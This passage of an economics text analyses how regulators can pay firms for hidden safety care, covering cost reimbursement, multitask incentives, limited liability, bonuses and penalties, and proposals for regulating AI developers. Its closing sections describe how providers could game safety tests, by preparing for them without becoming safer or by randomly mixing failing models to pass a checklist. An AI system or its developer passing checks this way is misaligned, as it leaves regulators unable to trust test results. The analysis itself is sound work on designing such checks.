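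Bougheas and Worrall reached a similar result for cost padding. When an audit reveals only a firm's total cost, the regulator should pay low-cost firms a fixed price without checking their accounts, and audit the rest. Only the high-cost firms then pad. If auditors can separate padding from true cost, high-cost firms stop padding because they would be caught, but there is some padding among low-cost firms. In both cases the regulator audits firms with high costs and doesn't check how the others kept theirs low. This is harmless only if the low-cost firms have done all of the safety work.

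## When does a reward for low cost make a firm less safe?

The menus and audits described so far rely on an inspector who can verify all of the safety work, so a firm can lower its bill only by doing the same work more cheaply. Suppose now that part of the work is care that no inspector sees. Some care is booked, meaning that the firm pays for it and the spending passes through the accounts, although the auditors can't tell how much of the total went on care. If s is this spending, audited cost becomes

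C = β − e + s

Suppose two firms each have a type of $100 million. Managers at the first save $14 million and spend $4 million on care, while managers at the second save only $10 million and spend nothing on care. Both firms have an audited cost of $90 million, so a contract that pays according to audited cost pays them the same.

### What an accident has to cost the firm

Suppose care costs $4 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. A firm with cost share b bears only 4b of that spending, because the regulator repays the rest. Let L be what an accident would cost the firm itself, in millions of dollars, after limited liability has capped what it pays to victims. Care lowers the firm's expected loss by 0.01L, so the firm takes care only if 0.01L is at least 4b, or

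L ≥ 400b

Under a fixed price, b is 1, and care is worthwhile for the firm only if an accident would cost it at least $400 million. When b is one half, the threshold is $200 million. Under cost reimbursement, b is 0, and any loss is enough because care costs the firm nothing.

This holds only if the regulator refuses to reimburse the cost of the accident. If it treats repairs and damages as ordinary costs, the firm bears only bL of them, and care is financially worthwhile for the firm when 0.01bL is at least 4b. Because b cancels, the threshold for L is $400 million for every positive b. A fully reimbursed firm (b = 0) gains nothing from care.

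A firm with $50 million to lose, as in the earlier liability example, takes care only if it bears no more than an eighth of its costs. In the running example, a single contract with b at one eighth costs the regulator $107.3 million on average, including the $4 million of care. A regulator that ignored care and chose the cheapest single contract would set b at three-quarters and pay $99.4 million. (Neither figure includes the firm's expected payments to victims, which the regulator has to cover but the victims receive.) Getting the firm to take care therefore costs about $7.9 million a year.

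If an accident would do $1 billion of harm, care prevents $10 million of expected harm a year, and the weak reward is worth its cost. If an accident would do $500 million of harm, care prevents only $5 million a year. The regulator would then do better to keep the strong reward and accept the extra risk, even though the care costs only $4 million.

A menu makes the problem worse in one respect, because it gives the strongest reward for cutting costs to the firm with the lowest cost. With $4 million of care added, the earlier two-contract menu becomes a fixed price of $99 million or a fee of $54.5 million plus half of audited cost. The regulator also adds a little to each contract to cover the firm's expected accident costs. The low-cost firm still takes the fixed price, and the high-cost firm the contract that pays half of audited cost. If an accident would cost either firm $300 million,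 only the high-cost firm takes care, so a regulator that audits only firms reporting high costs would miss the firm that doesn't.

### When tasks compete for attention

Taking care often requires attention rather than money. For example, a supervisor might walk round the plant before a restart, or an engineer might follow up an odd reading that is probably nothing. The accounts do not show whether they did.

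Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone who has several tasks when it can measure only some of them. Their example is a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to neglect curiosity and clear writing in favour of the basic skills that the tests cover.

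In the model, the employer offers a wage that rises in a straight line with measured performance. The worker then decides once how much effort to give each task, the measurements come in with some random error, and the employer pays. The worker dislikes risk and the employer does not. There is no hidden type, so the whole difficulty is moral hazard. If the employer can measure one task and cannot measure the other at all, its best reward per unit of measured performance is

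α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured one. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes harder as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much harder each becomes when the worker does more of the other. The worker's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the size of the measurement error.

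For a worker who does not mind risk, r is 0 and the reward is B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much unmeasured effort the worker drops when putting one more unit of effort into the measured task. So the employer should pay what the measured work is worth, minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces.

For a regulated firm, the measured task is reducing the audited cost, in dollars, so B₁ is 1 and α is the cost share b. Suppose each further dollar of savings displaces a quarter of a unit of care. If a unit of care prevents $2 of harm, b should be one half. If it prevents $4, b should be 0, which is cost reimbursement. Above $4, the formula gives a negative b, as under the percentage fees that US purchasing rules ban. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that when a worker can always worsen measured performance for free, as a firm can by wasting money, the employer may do best to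 offer no reward.

In the model, a flat payment can be best even when the worker doesn't mind risk and the measure is good. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a builder who divides attention between finishing on time, which the owner can measure, and workmanship and helpful advice, which the owner can't. They assume the job is worthless if the builder gives no attention to workmanship and advice. Any bonus for speed draws all the builder's attention to speed, so the best contract pays a fixed sum. They suggest this is why contracts for home remodelling rarely reward timely completion, while contracts for commercial buildings, where buyers can specify and monitor quality, often do.

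An employer can usually encourage a task either by rewarding it or by weakening the rewards for tasks that compete with it. When it cannot measure the task at all, it can only do the second. Cost reimbursement does this for safety by weakening the reward for cutting costs. It makes the plant safer only if the managers spend the freed attention on care, without extra pay, rather than working less. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people take some pleasure in work up to a limit, and that within the limit they are willing to divide their time as the employer prefers.

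Holmstrom and Milgrom's evidence comes from ordinary business. Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein found that American electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff, rather than independent agents on commission, when each person's sales were hard to measure. In fast food, franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation is that franchisees own the long-term value of the restaurant and so have a reason not to run it down. These patterns fit the theory, but none of them concerns accidents.

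The franchise example also suggests that a strong reward for low cost is most dangerous to the precautions that protect only other people. A regulated firm usually owns its plant, so even under a fixed price it has a reason to grease the bearings and prevent fires that would destroy the building. That reason doesn't extend to protecting its neighbours' houses, which it doesn't own.

### Hidden care in a regulated monopoly

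Laffont (1995), in *Regulation, Moral Hazard and Insurance of Environmental Risks*, applied the same concern to a regulated monopoly. He suspected that regulation or competition could make managers focus so much on cutting costs that they took too much risk. According to Hiriart and Thomas, who later extended his model, the firm in it has one of two types and either takes care or does not. The burden on its managers depends only on the sum of their cost-saving effort and their care. All of the care is unbooked, meaning that it adds to the managers' burden but never appears in the audited cost.

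Laffont worked out the best contract only for two extreme cases. If an accident is almost certain without care, the regulator faces the usual trade-off between effort and rent, and the ordinary menu of contracts is best. If care hardly changes the chance of an accident, the regulator should ask for no cost-saving effort and therefore reimburse the firm's costs.

The difference comes from how much the firm has to lose in an accident before it will take care. Hiriart and Thomas write p₁ for the chance of avoiding an accident with care and p₀ for the chance without it, and ψ₁(e) and ψ₀(e) for the managers' burden in each case. The firm takes care only if the fine f for an accident satisfies

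f ≥ [ψ₁(e) − ψ₀(e)] / (p₁ − p₀)

When care changes the odds of an accident only slightly, the denominator is tiny, so the fine has to be very large. If the firm had unlimited funds, the regulator could raise its payment by the fine that a careful firm expects to pay, and being unable to observe care would cost the regulator nothing extra. But the firm in Hiriart and Thomas's model has no assets of its own, and limited liability means that it can't end up with a loss after an accident. The regulator must therefore pay the firm $360 million on top of its costs before it can take away a fine of that size, and the firm keeps the money in the 99 years out of 100 without an accident.

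To see the effect on the reward for low cost, suppose care takes 4 units of the managers' attention, measured on the same scale as their cost-saving effort, e. Their burden is (e + 4)²/40 with care and e²/40 without it. The chance of avoiding an accident is 99 per cent with care and 98 per cent without. The regulator knows the firm's type and holds it to a particular audited cost, so managers who neglected care would use the spare attention to rest, not to cut costs further. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

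Efficient managers would divide 20 units of attention into 16 of cost saving and 4 of care. To make them take care, the regulator needs a fine of 360, which leaves the firm with an expected profit of about 346. If the regulator asks for no cost saving, the managers are less busy and can take care more easily, so a fine of 40 is enough and the firm's expected profit is about 39. Each unit of cost-saving effort lowers the bill by 1 and adds about 19 to the firm's profit. With the cost of public funds at 0.3, that extra profit costs society almost 6, so reimbursement is clearly better. These odds are close to the extreme at which Laffont found the same result.

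Even under reimbursement, the firm makes 39 for care that costs its managers only 0.4. Laffont, like Hiriart and Thomas, avoids the question of whether care is worth that payment by assuming an accident would do enough harm to justify it. In this example, with λ at 0.3, the harm would have to exceed about $2.5 billion. Below that, society does better to take the cost savings and accept the higher risk.

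The calculation changes if the firm has money of its own. A firm with $50 million in assets can pay a $40 million fine itself, so under reimbursement the regulator can get it to take care without leaving it a large profit. The firm could not pay a $360 million fine. *Risky utilities* (2016) models an operator that might cut maintenance and risk a breakdown, and proposes that the regulator require it to hold enough equity.

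### When the regulator should reward low cost more strongly

In Hiriart and Thomas's model, the firm's type can lie anywhere in a range, and effort and care need not be perfect substitutes. The firm knows its type before it signs. The regulator offers a contract for each type that sets an audited cost, a payment and a fine. The firm chooses a contract, the managers choose their effort and care, and the regulator then sees the cost and whether there has been an accident. As in Laffont's model, the regulator wants care from every type.

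The best contract turns on whether the profit that the firm makes from limited liability rises or falls as the regulator asks for more cost saving. That profit is

R₁(e) = p₁·[ψ₁(e) − ψ₀(e)]/(p₁ − p₀) − ψ₁(e)

More cost saving affects it in two ways. If tired managers find care harder, the fine has to rise, and the payment has to rise with it. But more cost saving also costs the managers more effort, which uses up some of the profit. Working through the formula, the profit rises with effort when

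ψ₁′(e)/ψ₀′(e) > p₁/p₀

The left side measures how much harder care makes the last unit of cost saving. The right side is the chance of avoiding an accident with care divided by the chance without it, which in the example is 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01. So if care makes the last unit of cost saving more than about 1 per cent harder, the regulator should weaken the reward for low cost. When accidents are rare, even a small conflict between care and cost saving is enough to justify weakening it.

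If the profit from limited liability rises with effort, every type of firm should make less than the efficient effort, including the type with the lowest cost. In the standard menu, that type gets a fixed price and makes the efficient effort. Here, low-cost firms already earn enough extra profit from limited liability to keep them from claiming high costs, so the regulator leaves them no further information rent.

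The opposite happens when care is a burden but barely interferes with cost saving. Suppose care costs the managers 4 however hard they work to cut costs. The fine then has to be 400, and the regulator has to leave the firm with 400 before the fine, whatever else it asks for. Since the regulator is paying so much, it can demand more cost saving without raising the payment. If it knows the firm's type and λ is 0.3, it asks for an effort of 26, although 20 would be efficient. Hiriart and Thomas find that when the regulator does not know the type, it should hold all firms to the same audited cost and ask each for more than the efficient effort, so a firm whose plant is expensive to run has to work the hardest.

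If the two effects cancel exactly, limited liability adds a constant sum to the firm's profit, and Laffont and Tirole's earlier rule for choosing effort still holds.

From these results, Hiriart and Thomas conclude that rewards for low cost and for care are always compatible, while Laffont concluded that strong rewards for low cost may conflict with safety. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Hiriart and Thomas mean that some contract will produce both cost saving and care if the regulator pays the firm enough. They add that if the necessary profits were too expensive, the regulator would return to Laffont's solution, in which the firm makes no effort to cut costs. A regulator with a limited budget is likely to find Laffont's conclusion more useful.

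In both models, accidents are the only evidence of care and the regulator can set fines as it likes. In Hiriart and Thomas's model, one agency also controls both payment and safety. In practice, separate agencies often do these jobs, and Hiriart and Thomas suspect that this makes the conflict worse. An economic regulator that gets the credit for lower bills has little reason to consider accidents that another agency handles.

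### What reimbursement leaves unpaid

Even a regulator that reimburses all of a firm's expenses does not compensate managers for their effort, or the firm for sales it loses while a plant is shut for an inspection. The table compares four ways in which taking care might burden the firm. In each, care cuts the chance of an accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, and the entries show how much an accident must cost the firm, in millions of dollars, before it takes care.

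| What care involves | Fixed price (b = 1) | Half share (b = 0.5) | Reimbursement (b = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booked spending of 4 | 400 | 200 | 0 |
| Attention that would otherwise take 4 off the bill | 400 | 200 | 40 |
| A delay that loses 4 in sales | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Unbooked work worth 4 that also uncovers 3 of savings | 100 | 250 | 400 |

The second row uses the running example's linear contracts, which have no cost target, so the managers give 20b units of attention in total, whether or not they take care. If they use 4 of these units for care, the bill is 4 higher and the firm loses 4b. Reimbursement removes the reward for using that attention elsewhere, but care still tires the managers, at a cost of 0.4. An accident therefore has to cost the firm at least 40 for them to take care.

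When taking care means losing sales, a firm has the same incentive to take care whether the regulator pays a fixed price or reimburses costs. A plant that stops for an extra week of checks loses the same revenue under either contract, because lost sales do not appear as a cost in its accounts. The regulator could pay for the lost week, but then the firm would have a reason to exaggerate how much it would have sold. In an industry where care mainly causes delay, a regulator that chose reimbursement to improve safety would therefore give up the savings from the firm's effort to cut costs and get no more care in return.

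The fixed price does better in the last row. An engineer who inspects every valve may find both a leak that would have injured someone and steam that the plant has been wasting for years. Under a fixed price the firm keeps the savings, so it has a financial reason to inspect even if an accident would cost it only $100 million. Under reimbursement the savings go to the regulator, and an accident would have to cost the firm $400 million to give it the same reason. If the savings exceeded 4, a firm on a fixed price would inspect for the money alone.

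Cost saving and care are complements when one makes the other easier or more rewarding. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, C₁₂ is then negative, and the employer should pay more than the measured work is worth, because extra effort on it brings extra unmeasured work along with it. (Hiriart and Thomas use the word differently. They call effort and care complements when care makes cost saving harder, which Holmstrom and Milgrom would call substitutes.)

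Many precautions save a firm money up to a point, beyond which they cost more than they save. Regular maintenance prevents breakdowns as well as accidents, so a firm that bears its own costs wants to do a lot of it. But the last few inspections before a restart are likely to find nothing, and they delay the restart by a day. A fixed price might therefore encourage sensible maintenance and discourage the final inspections in the same plant. Which effect is larger depends on the technology and can't be determined from theory.

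### Measuring care

Fixed prices become less dangerous as the regulator gets better at observing care. Suppose a firm on a fixed price would lose $100 million in an accident. Care costs it $4 million and lowers its expected loss by $1 million, so the firm will take care only if doing so saves it at least another $3 million. If an inspector would catch neglect half the time, a fine of $6 million is enough. Without inspections, the regulator would have to raise the firm's loss in an accident by $300 million to get the same result. If the inspector also wrongly faults one careful firm in ten, the fine only has to rise to $7.5 million, and the regulator adds $0.75 million to the price to cover the fines that careful firms will pay by mistake.

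This agrees with Holmstrom and Milgrom's account of factory piece rates, which are fairly rare and often come with close monitoring of quality. Better checks on quality make it safer to pay workers for quantity. But the check has to cover the care that matters, or the firm will work toward passing the check instead. In 1989, a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography classes the answers to a statewide test of basic skills to improve her own performance rating. Similarly, a plant that knows which gauges the inspector reads can maintain those and neglect the rest.

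Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *Provision of Quality and Power of Incentive Schemes in Regulated Industries*, distinguished goods whose quality buyers can judge before they buy from goods whose quality they discover only afterwards. When buyers can judge quality in advance, the regulator can use sales to reward it directly. When they can't, current sales don't reflect quality, so the regulator has to use the share of cost it repays to encourage both quality and low cost.

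Publishing a firm's quality can help buyers judge it. *Information Disclosure and the Equivalence of Prospective Payment and Cost Reimbursement* (Ma and Mak, 2015) studies a health insurer that observes a hospital's quality and cost and decides what to tell patients. Better quality costs the hospital more but attracts more patients. If the insurer pays a fixed price and discloses quality fully, the hospital has a reason to keep its costs down and can still profit from good care. This depends on patients both choosing the hospital and benefiting from its quality. A chemical plant's customers may not live near it, so publishing its safety record would affect its sales much less.

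The regulator could also separate spending on care from the rest of the budget, repay it in full and put everything else on a fixed price. In theory, this removes the conflict over booked care. But it also reimburses the firm for any ordinary maintenance it manages to charge to the safety account, so the regulator needs auditors who can tell the two apart. If they could do that reliably, much of the care would no longer be hidden from the regulator.

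In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer with two workers gives one the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong rewards, and the other the tasks that are hardest to measure, with weak rewards. A regulator could split the work in the same way, paying the operator a fixed price to run the plant and paying an independent team for its time to inspect it. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that an employer who cannot reward performance well should restrict what its staff may do. For a regulator, that would mean combining reimbursement with detailed rules about how managers spend their time.

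The work can be divided only when the tasks are separable. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the counterexample of a factory worker whose speed and workmanship go into the same object. Similarly, an inspection team whose costs are reimbursed can recommend a plant shutdown, but unless it also has the authority to order one, the decision belongs to an operator working under a fixed-price contract.

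## Can the regulator pay for safety results instead of safety spending?

A regulator that ties payment to accidents instead of spending can offer a bonus for each year without one or charge a penalty afterwards.

### A bonus or a penalty

The care described in the previous section costs $4 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Suppose the firm has nothing else to lose from an accident. If the regulator offers a bonus for an accident-free year, a careful firm collects it with probability 0.99 and a careless firm with probability 0.98. Care therefore raises the firm's expected income by 1 per cent of the bonus, which covers the $4 million only if the bonus is at least $400 million. The regulator pays a careful firm that bonus in 99 years out of 100, so it spends an average of $396 million a year to obtain care that costs $4 million, and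 the firm keeps the other $392 million.

A $400 million penalty gives the firm the same incentive, because the incentive depends on the difference between the firm's payoff in a year with an accident and in a year without one. A careful firm has a 1 per cent chance of an accident, so it expects to pay $4 million a year in penalties. The regulator can pay the firm $8 million in advance, half for the care and half for the expected penalty. The regulator gets $4 million back on average, so its net cost is $4 million, the same as the cost of the care.

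The penalty works only if the firm can pay it. After an accident, the firm has $4 million of the advance left and must pay the other $396 million itself. If it has less than that, the regulator has to make up the difference with a bonus.

| What the firm can lose | Regulator pays after a good year | Firm pays after an accident | Regulator's average cost | Firm's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
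| 4 | 400 | 0 | 396 | 392 |
| 50 | 354 | 46 | 350 | 346 |
| 200 | 204 | 196 | 200 | 196 |
| 396 | 8 | 392 | 4 | 0 |

Each extra dollar the firm can lose saves the regulator a dollar. *The Benefits of Extended Liability* (Hiriart and Martimort, 2005) finds the same relationship when the firm can vary its care continuously rather than choose between two levels. Because the firm's profit costs taxpayers money, the regulator in this model also accepts less care than is efficient, and sets the gap between reward and fine below the harm an accident does.

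With the cost of public funds at 0.3, the $396 million bonus costs society about $119 million in lost output, plus the $4 million cost of care. The bonus is worth paying only if an accident would cause more than $12.3 billion in harm. The penalty is worthwhile once the harm exceeds $520 million.

These figures are for a contract that lasts one year. Over a longer period, the regulator could pay the firm about $396 million once, hold the money as a deposit and threaten to take it after any accident. The same money would provide the incentive every year. But the regulator could not promise to replace the deposit after an accident, because losing it would then cost the firm nothing.

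### Rare and very large harms

Suppose the accident is a hundred times rarer and does a hundred times more harm. Care still costs $4 million, but it cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. It prevents as much expected harm as before, so the public should value it as much. But the bonus has to rise to $40 billion, and a careless firm would collect it in 9,998 years out of 10,000. With λ at 0.3, the bonus would be worth paying only if the accident did more than $120 trillion of harm.

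The penalty would also have to be $40 billion. It would still cost the regulator only $4 million a year, but the firm would need almost $40 billion in assets to pay it. As in Hiriart and Thomas's condition for care, the required incentive grows as care makes less difference to the odds of an accident, whatever the firm's assets. For the worst accidents, a regulator that pays for results will therefore usually be unable to collect the penalty or afford the bonus.

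### Hidden costs and hidden care together

The calculation so far assumes that the regulator knows the firm's ordinary costs. Hiriart and Martimort (2004), in *Environmental Risk Regulation and Liability under Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard*, studied a firm whose production cost and care the regulator cannot observe. In their model, the regulator sets the firm's output, the price its customer pays, and a reward or fine that depends on whether an accident happens. Care takes effort but does not raise the production cost.

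If the firm could pay any fine, the regulator could treat inducing care and limiting the firm's information rent as separate problems. It would set the fine for an accident equal to the harm done to others, so both types of firm would take the efficient amount of care. It would then limit the low-cost firm's rent by buying less from the high-cost firm, as in Baron and Myerson's model.

Limited liability links the two problems. After an accident, the regulator can take all the profit it knows about, but a low-cost firm that has claimed high costs keeps the profit it has hidden. In the gas-detector example, a low-cost firm that equips ten sites at the high-cost firm's price hides $10 million. To get this firm to report its costs truthfully, the regulator has to let it earn $10 million more on average than the high-cost firm. The regulator could pay this as a flat sum, but adding about $10.1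 million to the firm's bonus for avoiding an accident costs the same on average and also leads the firm to take more care.

In symbols, with R(e) for the profit that a firm makes when the regulator induces care of e,

R(e_L) = (c_H − c_L)·q_H + R(e_H)

where c_L and c_H are the two types' unit costs, q_H is the high-cost firm's output, and e_L and e_H are the two types' levels of care. Any profit that the high-cost firm makes from its bonus adds to what the low-cost firm must receive, so the regulator trims the high-cost firm's bonus. The low-cost firm ends up taking more care, and the high-cost firm less, than if the regulator knew their costs. When the two types' costs are close, the regulator also cuts the high-cost firm's output by less than it would without limited liability, because some of the rent it pays now buys safety.

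In the previous section, the low-cost firm took a fixed price and neglected care. Here it is safer than the high-cost firm, partly because the regulator rewards results and partly because Hiriart and Martimort assume that care and cost saving don't compete. When they do compete, low costs are much weaker evidence that a firm is careful.

### Making the firm's partners pay

If the firm can't pay for an accident, a company that does business with it may be able to. CERCLA, the 1980 US law on contaminated sites, allows courts to hold liable a site's past and present owners and the companies that sent or carried waste there. In 1986, a court held Maryland Bank and Trust liable for a clean-up because the bank was in effect the site's owner.

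Hiriart and Martimort ask when extending liability in this way makes a firm safer. If the regulator controls the contract between the firm and its partner, the partner's wealth makes no difference. The regulator can require the partner to pay the firm the same sum whether or not there is an accident, which preserves the firm's incentive to take care. In practice, environmental regulators rarely have the power or expertise to control these contracts.

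A partner with all the bargaining power could demand the firm's entire $400 million bonus as the price of its business. The firm would then stop taking care, but the partner would still collect the bonus in 98 years out of 100, or $392 million a year on average. To get the firm to take care, the partner would have to leave it the entire bonus, so the partner would take the money instead and the regulator would pay for care without getting any.

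To change the partner's decision, the regulator has to widen the gap between the partner's payoff in a good year and its payoff after an accident. An extra 1 per cent chance of avoiding an accident must be worth the $396 million that the partner would have to leave with the firm on average, so the gap has to be $39.6 billion. The partner must also be able to lose nearly $39 billion, or the regulator will have to pay it a rent as well. In Hiriart and Martimort's model, where care can vary by small amounts, the partner weakens the firm's incentive without removing it, but the partner's rent adds to the firm's in the same way.

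If the partner is wealthy enough, the regulator therefore does not need to control the private contract. With a less wealthy partner, the firm takes less care, and a partner with very little money also earns a rent. Adding partners makes matters worse, because each tries to reduce the firm's profit without considering the others. The total wealth they need rises in proportion to their number.

When the firm has most of the bargaining power, a regulator that can pay rewards doesn't need the partner's money. Many US environmental agencies can impose fines but cannot pay for good performance. Without rewards, a fine larger than the firm's gain from the deal can backfire. The partner has to cover part of the fine after an accident, and it recovers the money by paying the firm less in good years. This makes good years less valuable to the firm, so it takes less care.

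In the 2004 model, the firm and its customer may have so little money that an accident can cost them only the value of their deal. They then take too little care, because the deal is worth less than the harm, and the customer buys even less from a high-cost firm than the regulator would want.

Insurance also makes another company's money available to pay victims. Hiriart and Martimort cite a US rule that required owners of underground storage tanks to show they could pay victims up to $1 million, from their own funds or through insurance. Insurance protects victims, but it encourages care only if the insurer can observe the firm's precautions and set the premium accordingly.

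### Making rivals pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a frontier AI developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. Each would owe a share in proportion to its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. The idea comes from the funds through which US insurers cover the obligations of an insolvent competitor.

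In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman cites an estimate that the Covid-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and suggests that someone might use an AI system to spread a more destructive virus. No developer could pay for that. If developers shared the bill, there would be more money for victims, and each developer would have a reason to monitor the others, agree on safety practices with them and share tools that make everyone's models safer.

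Suppose an accident does $500 million of harm, the firm responsible can pay $50 million, and four rivals split the remaining $450 million equally. If the firm takes care, each rival's expected bill falls by 1 per cent of $112.5 million, or about $1.1 million a year. Together the rivals save $4.5 million, slightly more than the cost of care, so they would gain by paying for it jointly or insisting on it, but none would gain by paying for it alone. The firm's own incentive is unchanged, since it still can't lose more than $50 million. The scheme therefore improves safety only if the rivals can organise and can tell whether the firm is taking care.

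Friedman argues that making competitors pay for part of the damage need not make a firm less careful. They need not pay until the responsible firm has exhausted its own means, so it would lose as much as it does today. But he also sees a case for rescuing a firm earlier, for example if it is close to an important advance in safety or if a less scrupulous company might buy its assets. Because an earlier rescue would weaken the firm's incentive to be careful, Friedman suggests that the rivals' payments could then be loans, and that a firm which needed them could lose access to government grants. He adds that the cost of any remaining carelessness would at least fall on rivals, who have a reason to prevent it, instead of on the public as it does today.

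Two weaknesses seem harder to fix. First, Friedman's suggested measures of riskiness mostly capture a developer's size. A developer that doubled its spending on care while staying the same size would owe the same share, so the formula would need a measure of care, which the regulator lacks. Second, as Friedman acknowledges, the scheme depends on courts holding the responsible firm liable. If they rarely do, its rivals face little risk of owing a share. Close cooperation between competitors could also conflict with antitrust law, although he thinks that genuine safety agreements would probably survive a challenge and that the statute could exempt them.

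### When the developer thinks the risk is small

Liability affects a firm's behaviour only through the losses the firm expects. A developer that puts the chance of an accident at a fifth of the regulator's estimate will respond as if the penalty were a fifth as large, even if it can pay in full.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, model disagreement between AI developers and a regulator about harm to the public. In the model, a developer can release an AI system to everyone at once or try it on a limited number of users first, and the harm grows with the number of users. Developers may be more optimistic than the regulator about this harm, but never more pessimistic, and the regulator can't observe what they believe.

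If the regulator and the developer agreed about the risk, and the developer could pay for any harm, a tax equal to the actual harm would lead the developer to make the right decisions about testing and release. The tax may not do this when they disagree. Suppose a release would bring in $100 million, and the regulator thinks it has a 1 per cent chance of doing $20 billion of harm. The expected harm is $200 million, so the regulator wants the system kept off the market. If the developer thinks the chance is 0.2 per cent, it expects to pay only $40 million in tax, so it releases the system.

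The regulator could instead tax the harm it expects, before any harm occurs. This would solve most of the problem if the developer's only choice were whether to release. But the tax does not lead to the right amount of testing, because an optimistic developer expects good results and therefore overvalues the test.

To see why, suppose 100 million people might eventually use a system, and each test user causes an expected net loss of $100. A test on *m* million people, up to one million, produces a clear result with probability √m. The regulator values a clear result at $100 million, so in millions of dollars the test is worth

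100√m − 100m

This is highest when m is 0.25, so the regulator wants a test on 250,000 people, which has an even chance of producing a clear result. A developer that values the result at $160 million, and pays enough tax to bear the full $100 loss per test user, would test on 640,000. Raising its cost to $160 per user would bring the test back to 250,000, but at that cost a developer that agreed with the regulator about the result's value would test on fewer than 100,000. Asking developers what they believe doesn't help, because the optimists would all claim to be pessimists to avoid the higher tax.

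Guerreiro and colleagues propose a limit on users in place of the tax. In the first stage, the regulator allows a full release if it expects the benefits to exceed the harm. Otherwise it caps the test at the number of people it considers best, which is 250,000 in the example. Every developer in the model wants to test on at least that many, because it bears little of the harm and is no more worried than the regulator. They therefore all test on exactly 250,000, so the regulator doesn't need to know what they believe.

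In the second stage, everyone sees the results and the regulator updates its estimate of the harm. It then either approves the system for everyone or orders the developer to withdraw it. If the test reveals nothing, the regulator keeps its original estimate and the system stays off the market. The policy also works under limited liability, because the regulator does not have to collect anything after an accident.

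The policy is best according to the regulator's beliefs, which Guerreiro and colleagues use to measure welfare. If the developer's optimism turns out to be right, the regulator may keep useful systems off the market. The second stage also works only if the developer can reverse the release. If it can't, for example because it has published the model for anyone to download, the regulator has to approve or forbid the release based on its initial estimate.

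More than 50 regulators have used limited trials in finance, following an approach that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority introduced in 2015. In April 2026, the AI developer Anthropic chose to restrict the release of its Claude Mythos model to learn about the risks first. Guerreiro and colleagues cite this decision as the kind of test that their model predicts. It shows that developers sometimes test voluntarily, but in their model an unregulated developer tests on too many people.

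### Paying for test results

The regulator could also base payment on safety tests instead of accidents. Suppose a careful firm passes a test 95 per cent of the time and a careless firm 45 per cent. Care then raises the chance of earning the bonus by 50 percentage points, so a bonus of $8 million is enough. This costs the regulator $7.6 million on average, compared with $396 million when the bonus rewards a year without an accident, and the whole saving comes from the test being better evidence of care.

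But suppose the firm can reach the same 95 per cent pass rate by spending $1 million on preparing for the test, without making anything safer. It would earn $6.6 million on average this way, compared with $3.6 million from real care, so the regulator would end up paying for test preparation.

In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) study a regulator that can see only how a model performs on a limited number of test cases, but providers know how good their models are. The regulator wants every provider that meets its standard to enter the market and every other provider to stay out.

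In this mechanism, a provider pays an entry fee and chooses a licence from a menu. The licence sets a limit on the provider's earnings that depends on its test results and never exceeds a fixed cap. The regulator designs the menu so that a non-compliant provider can't expect to recover its fee under any licence, while every compliant provider can expect a profit under at least one. Because the provider pays the fee in advance, the regulator does not need to collect a large fine later.

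One version works like a series of bets. If C is the fee, R the cap, τ the required average score and hᵢ the score on test case i, the licence is worth

C × (1 + λ₁(h₁ − τ)) × (1 + λ₂(h₂ − τ)) × …, up to a maximum of R

The provider chooses each λᵢ, which here is the size of a bet, not the cost of public funds. Suppose the fee is 15, the cap is 250, and the standard requires a model to pass more than 90 per cent of cases. With λᵢ at one half, the licence grows by 5 per cent after each pass and shrinks by 45 per cent after each failure. For a model that passes exactly 90 per cent of cases, the gains and losses cancel on average, so its provider can't expect to get back more than 15. A model that passes 98 per cent will typically reach the cap after about 80 cases, while one just above the standard needs many more.

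Singh and colleagues prove that such a menu can enforce a standard perfectly if and only if no mixture of non-compliant models counts as compliant and models exactly on the limit count as non-compliant. Mathematicians call a set of probability distributions with these two properties a credal set.

A checklist usually violates the first condition. Suppose a model must score more than 70 per cent on each of two tests to pass. One model scores 100 and 60, another scores 60 and 100, and both fail. A provider that sends each query to one of the two at random averages 80 on both tests and passes. Under any licence, the provider's expected income is the average of what the two models would earn separately. If the mixture is profitable, at least one of the failing models must be profitable too.

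The regulator could treat all such mixtures as non-compliant, but that would also exclude a single model that scores 80 on both tests. It could instead set a standard for a weighted average of the scores. A menu can enforce this standard perfectly, but the standard would let a high score on one test make up for a low score on the other.

Singh and colleagues tried the mechanism in three experiments. In the first, a simulated provider mixed three prohibited patterns of results. Its licence was profitable when the regulator compared the mixture with each pattern separately, but not when the regulator also prohibited mixtures.

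The second experiment used a standard set of bird photographs in which 95 per cent of the waterbirds in the training data appear against water, so a model can score well by relying on the background. The researchers compared an ordinary model, which often relied on the background, with one trained not to. After 300 cases used to set up the test, the second model's licence grew to the cap of 250, while the ordinary model's provider did not recover its fee of 15. The difference came mainly from the hard cases, such as waterbirds on land.

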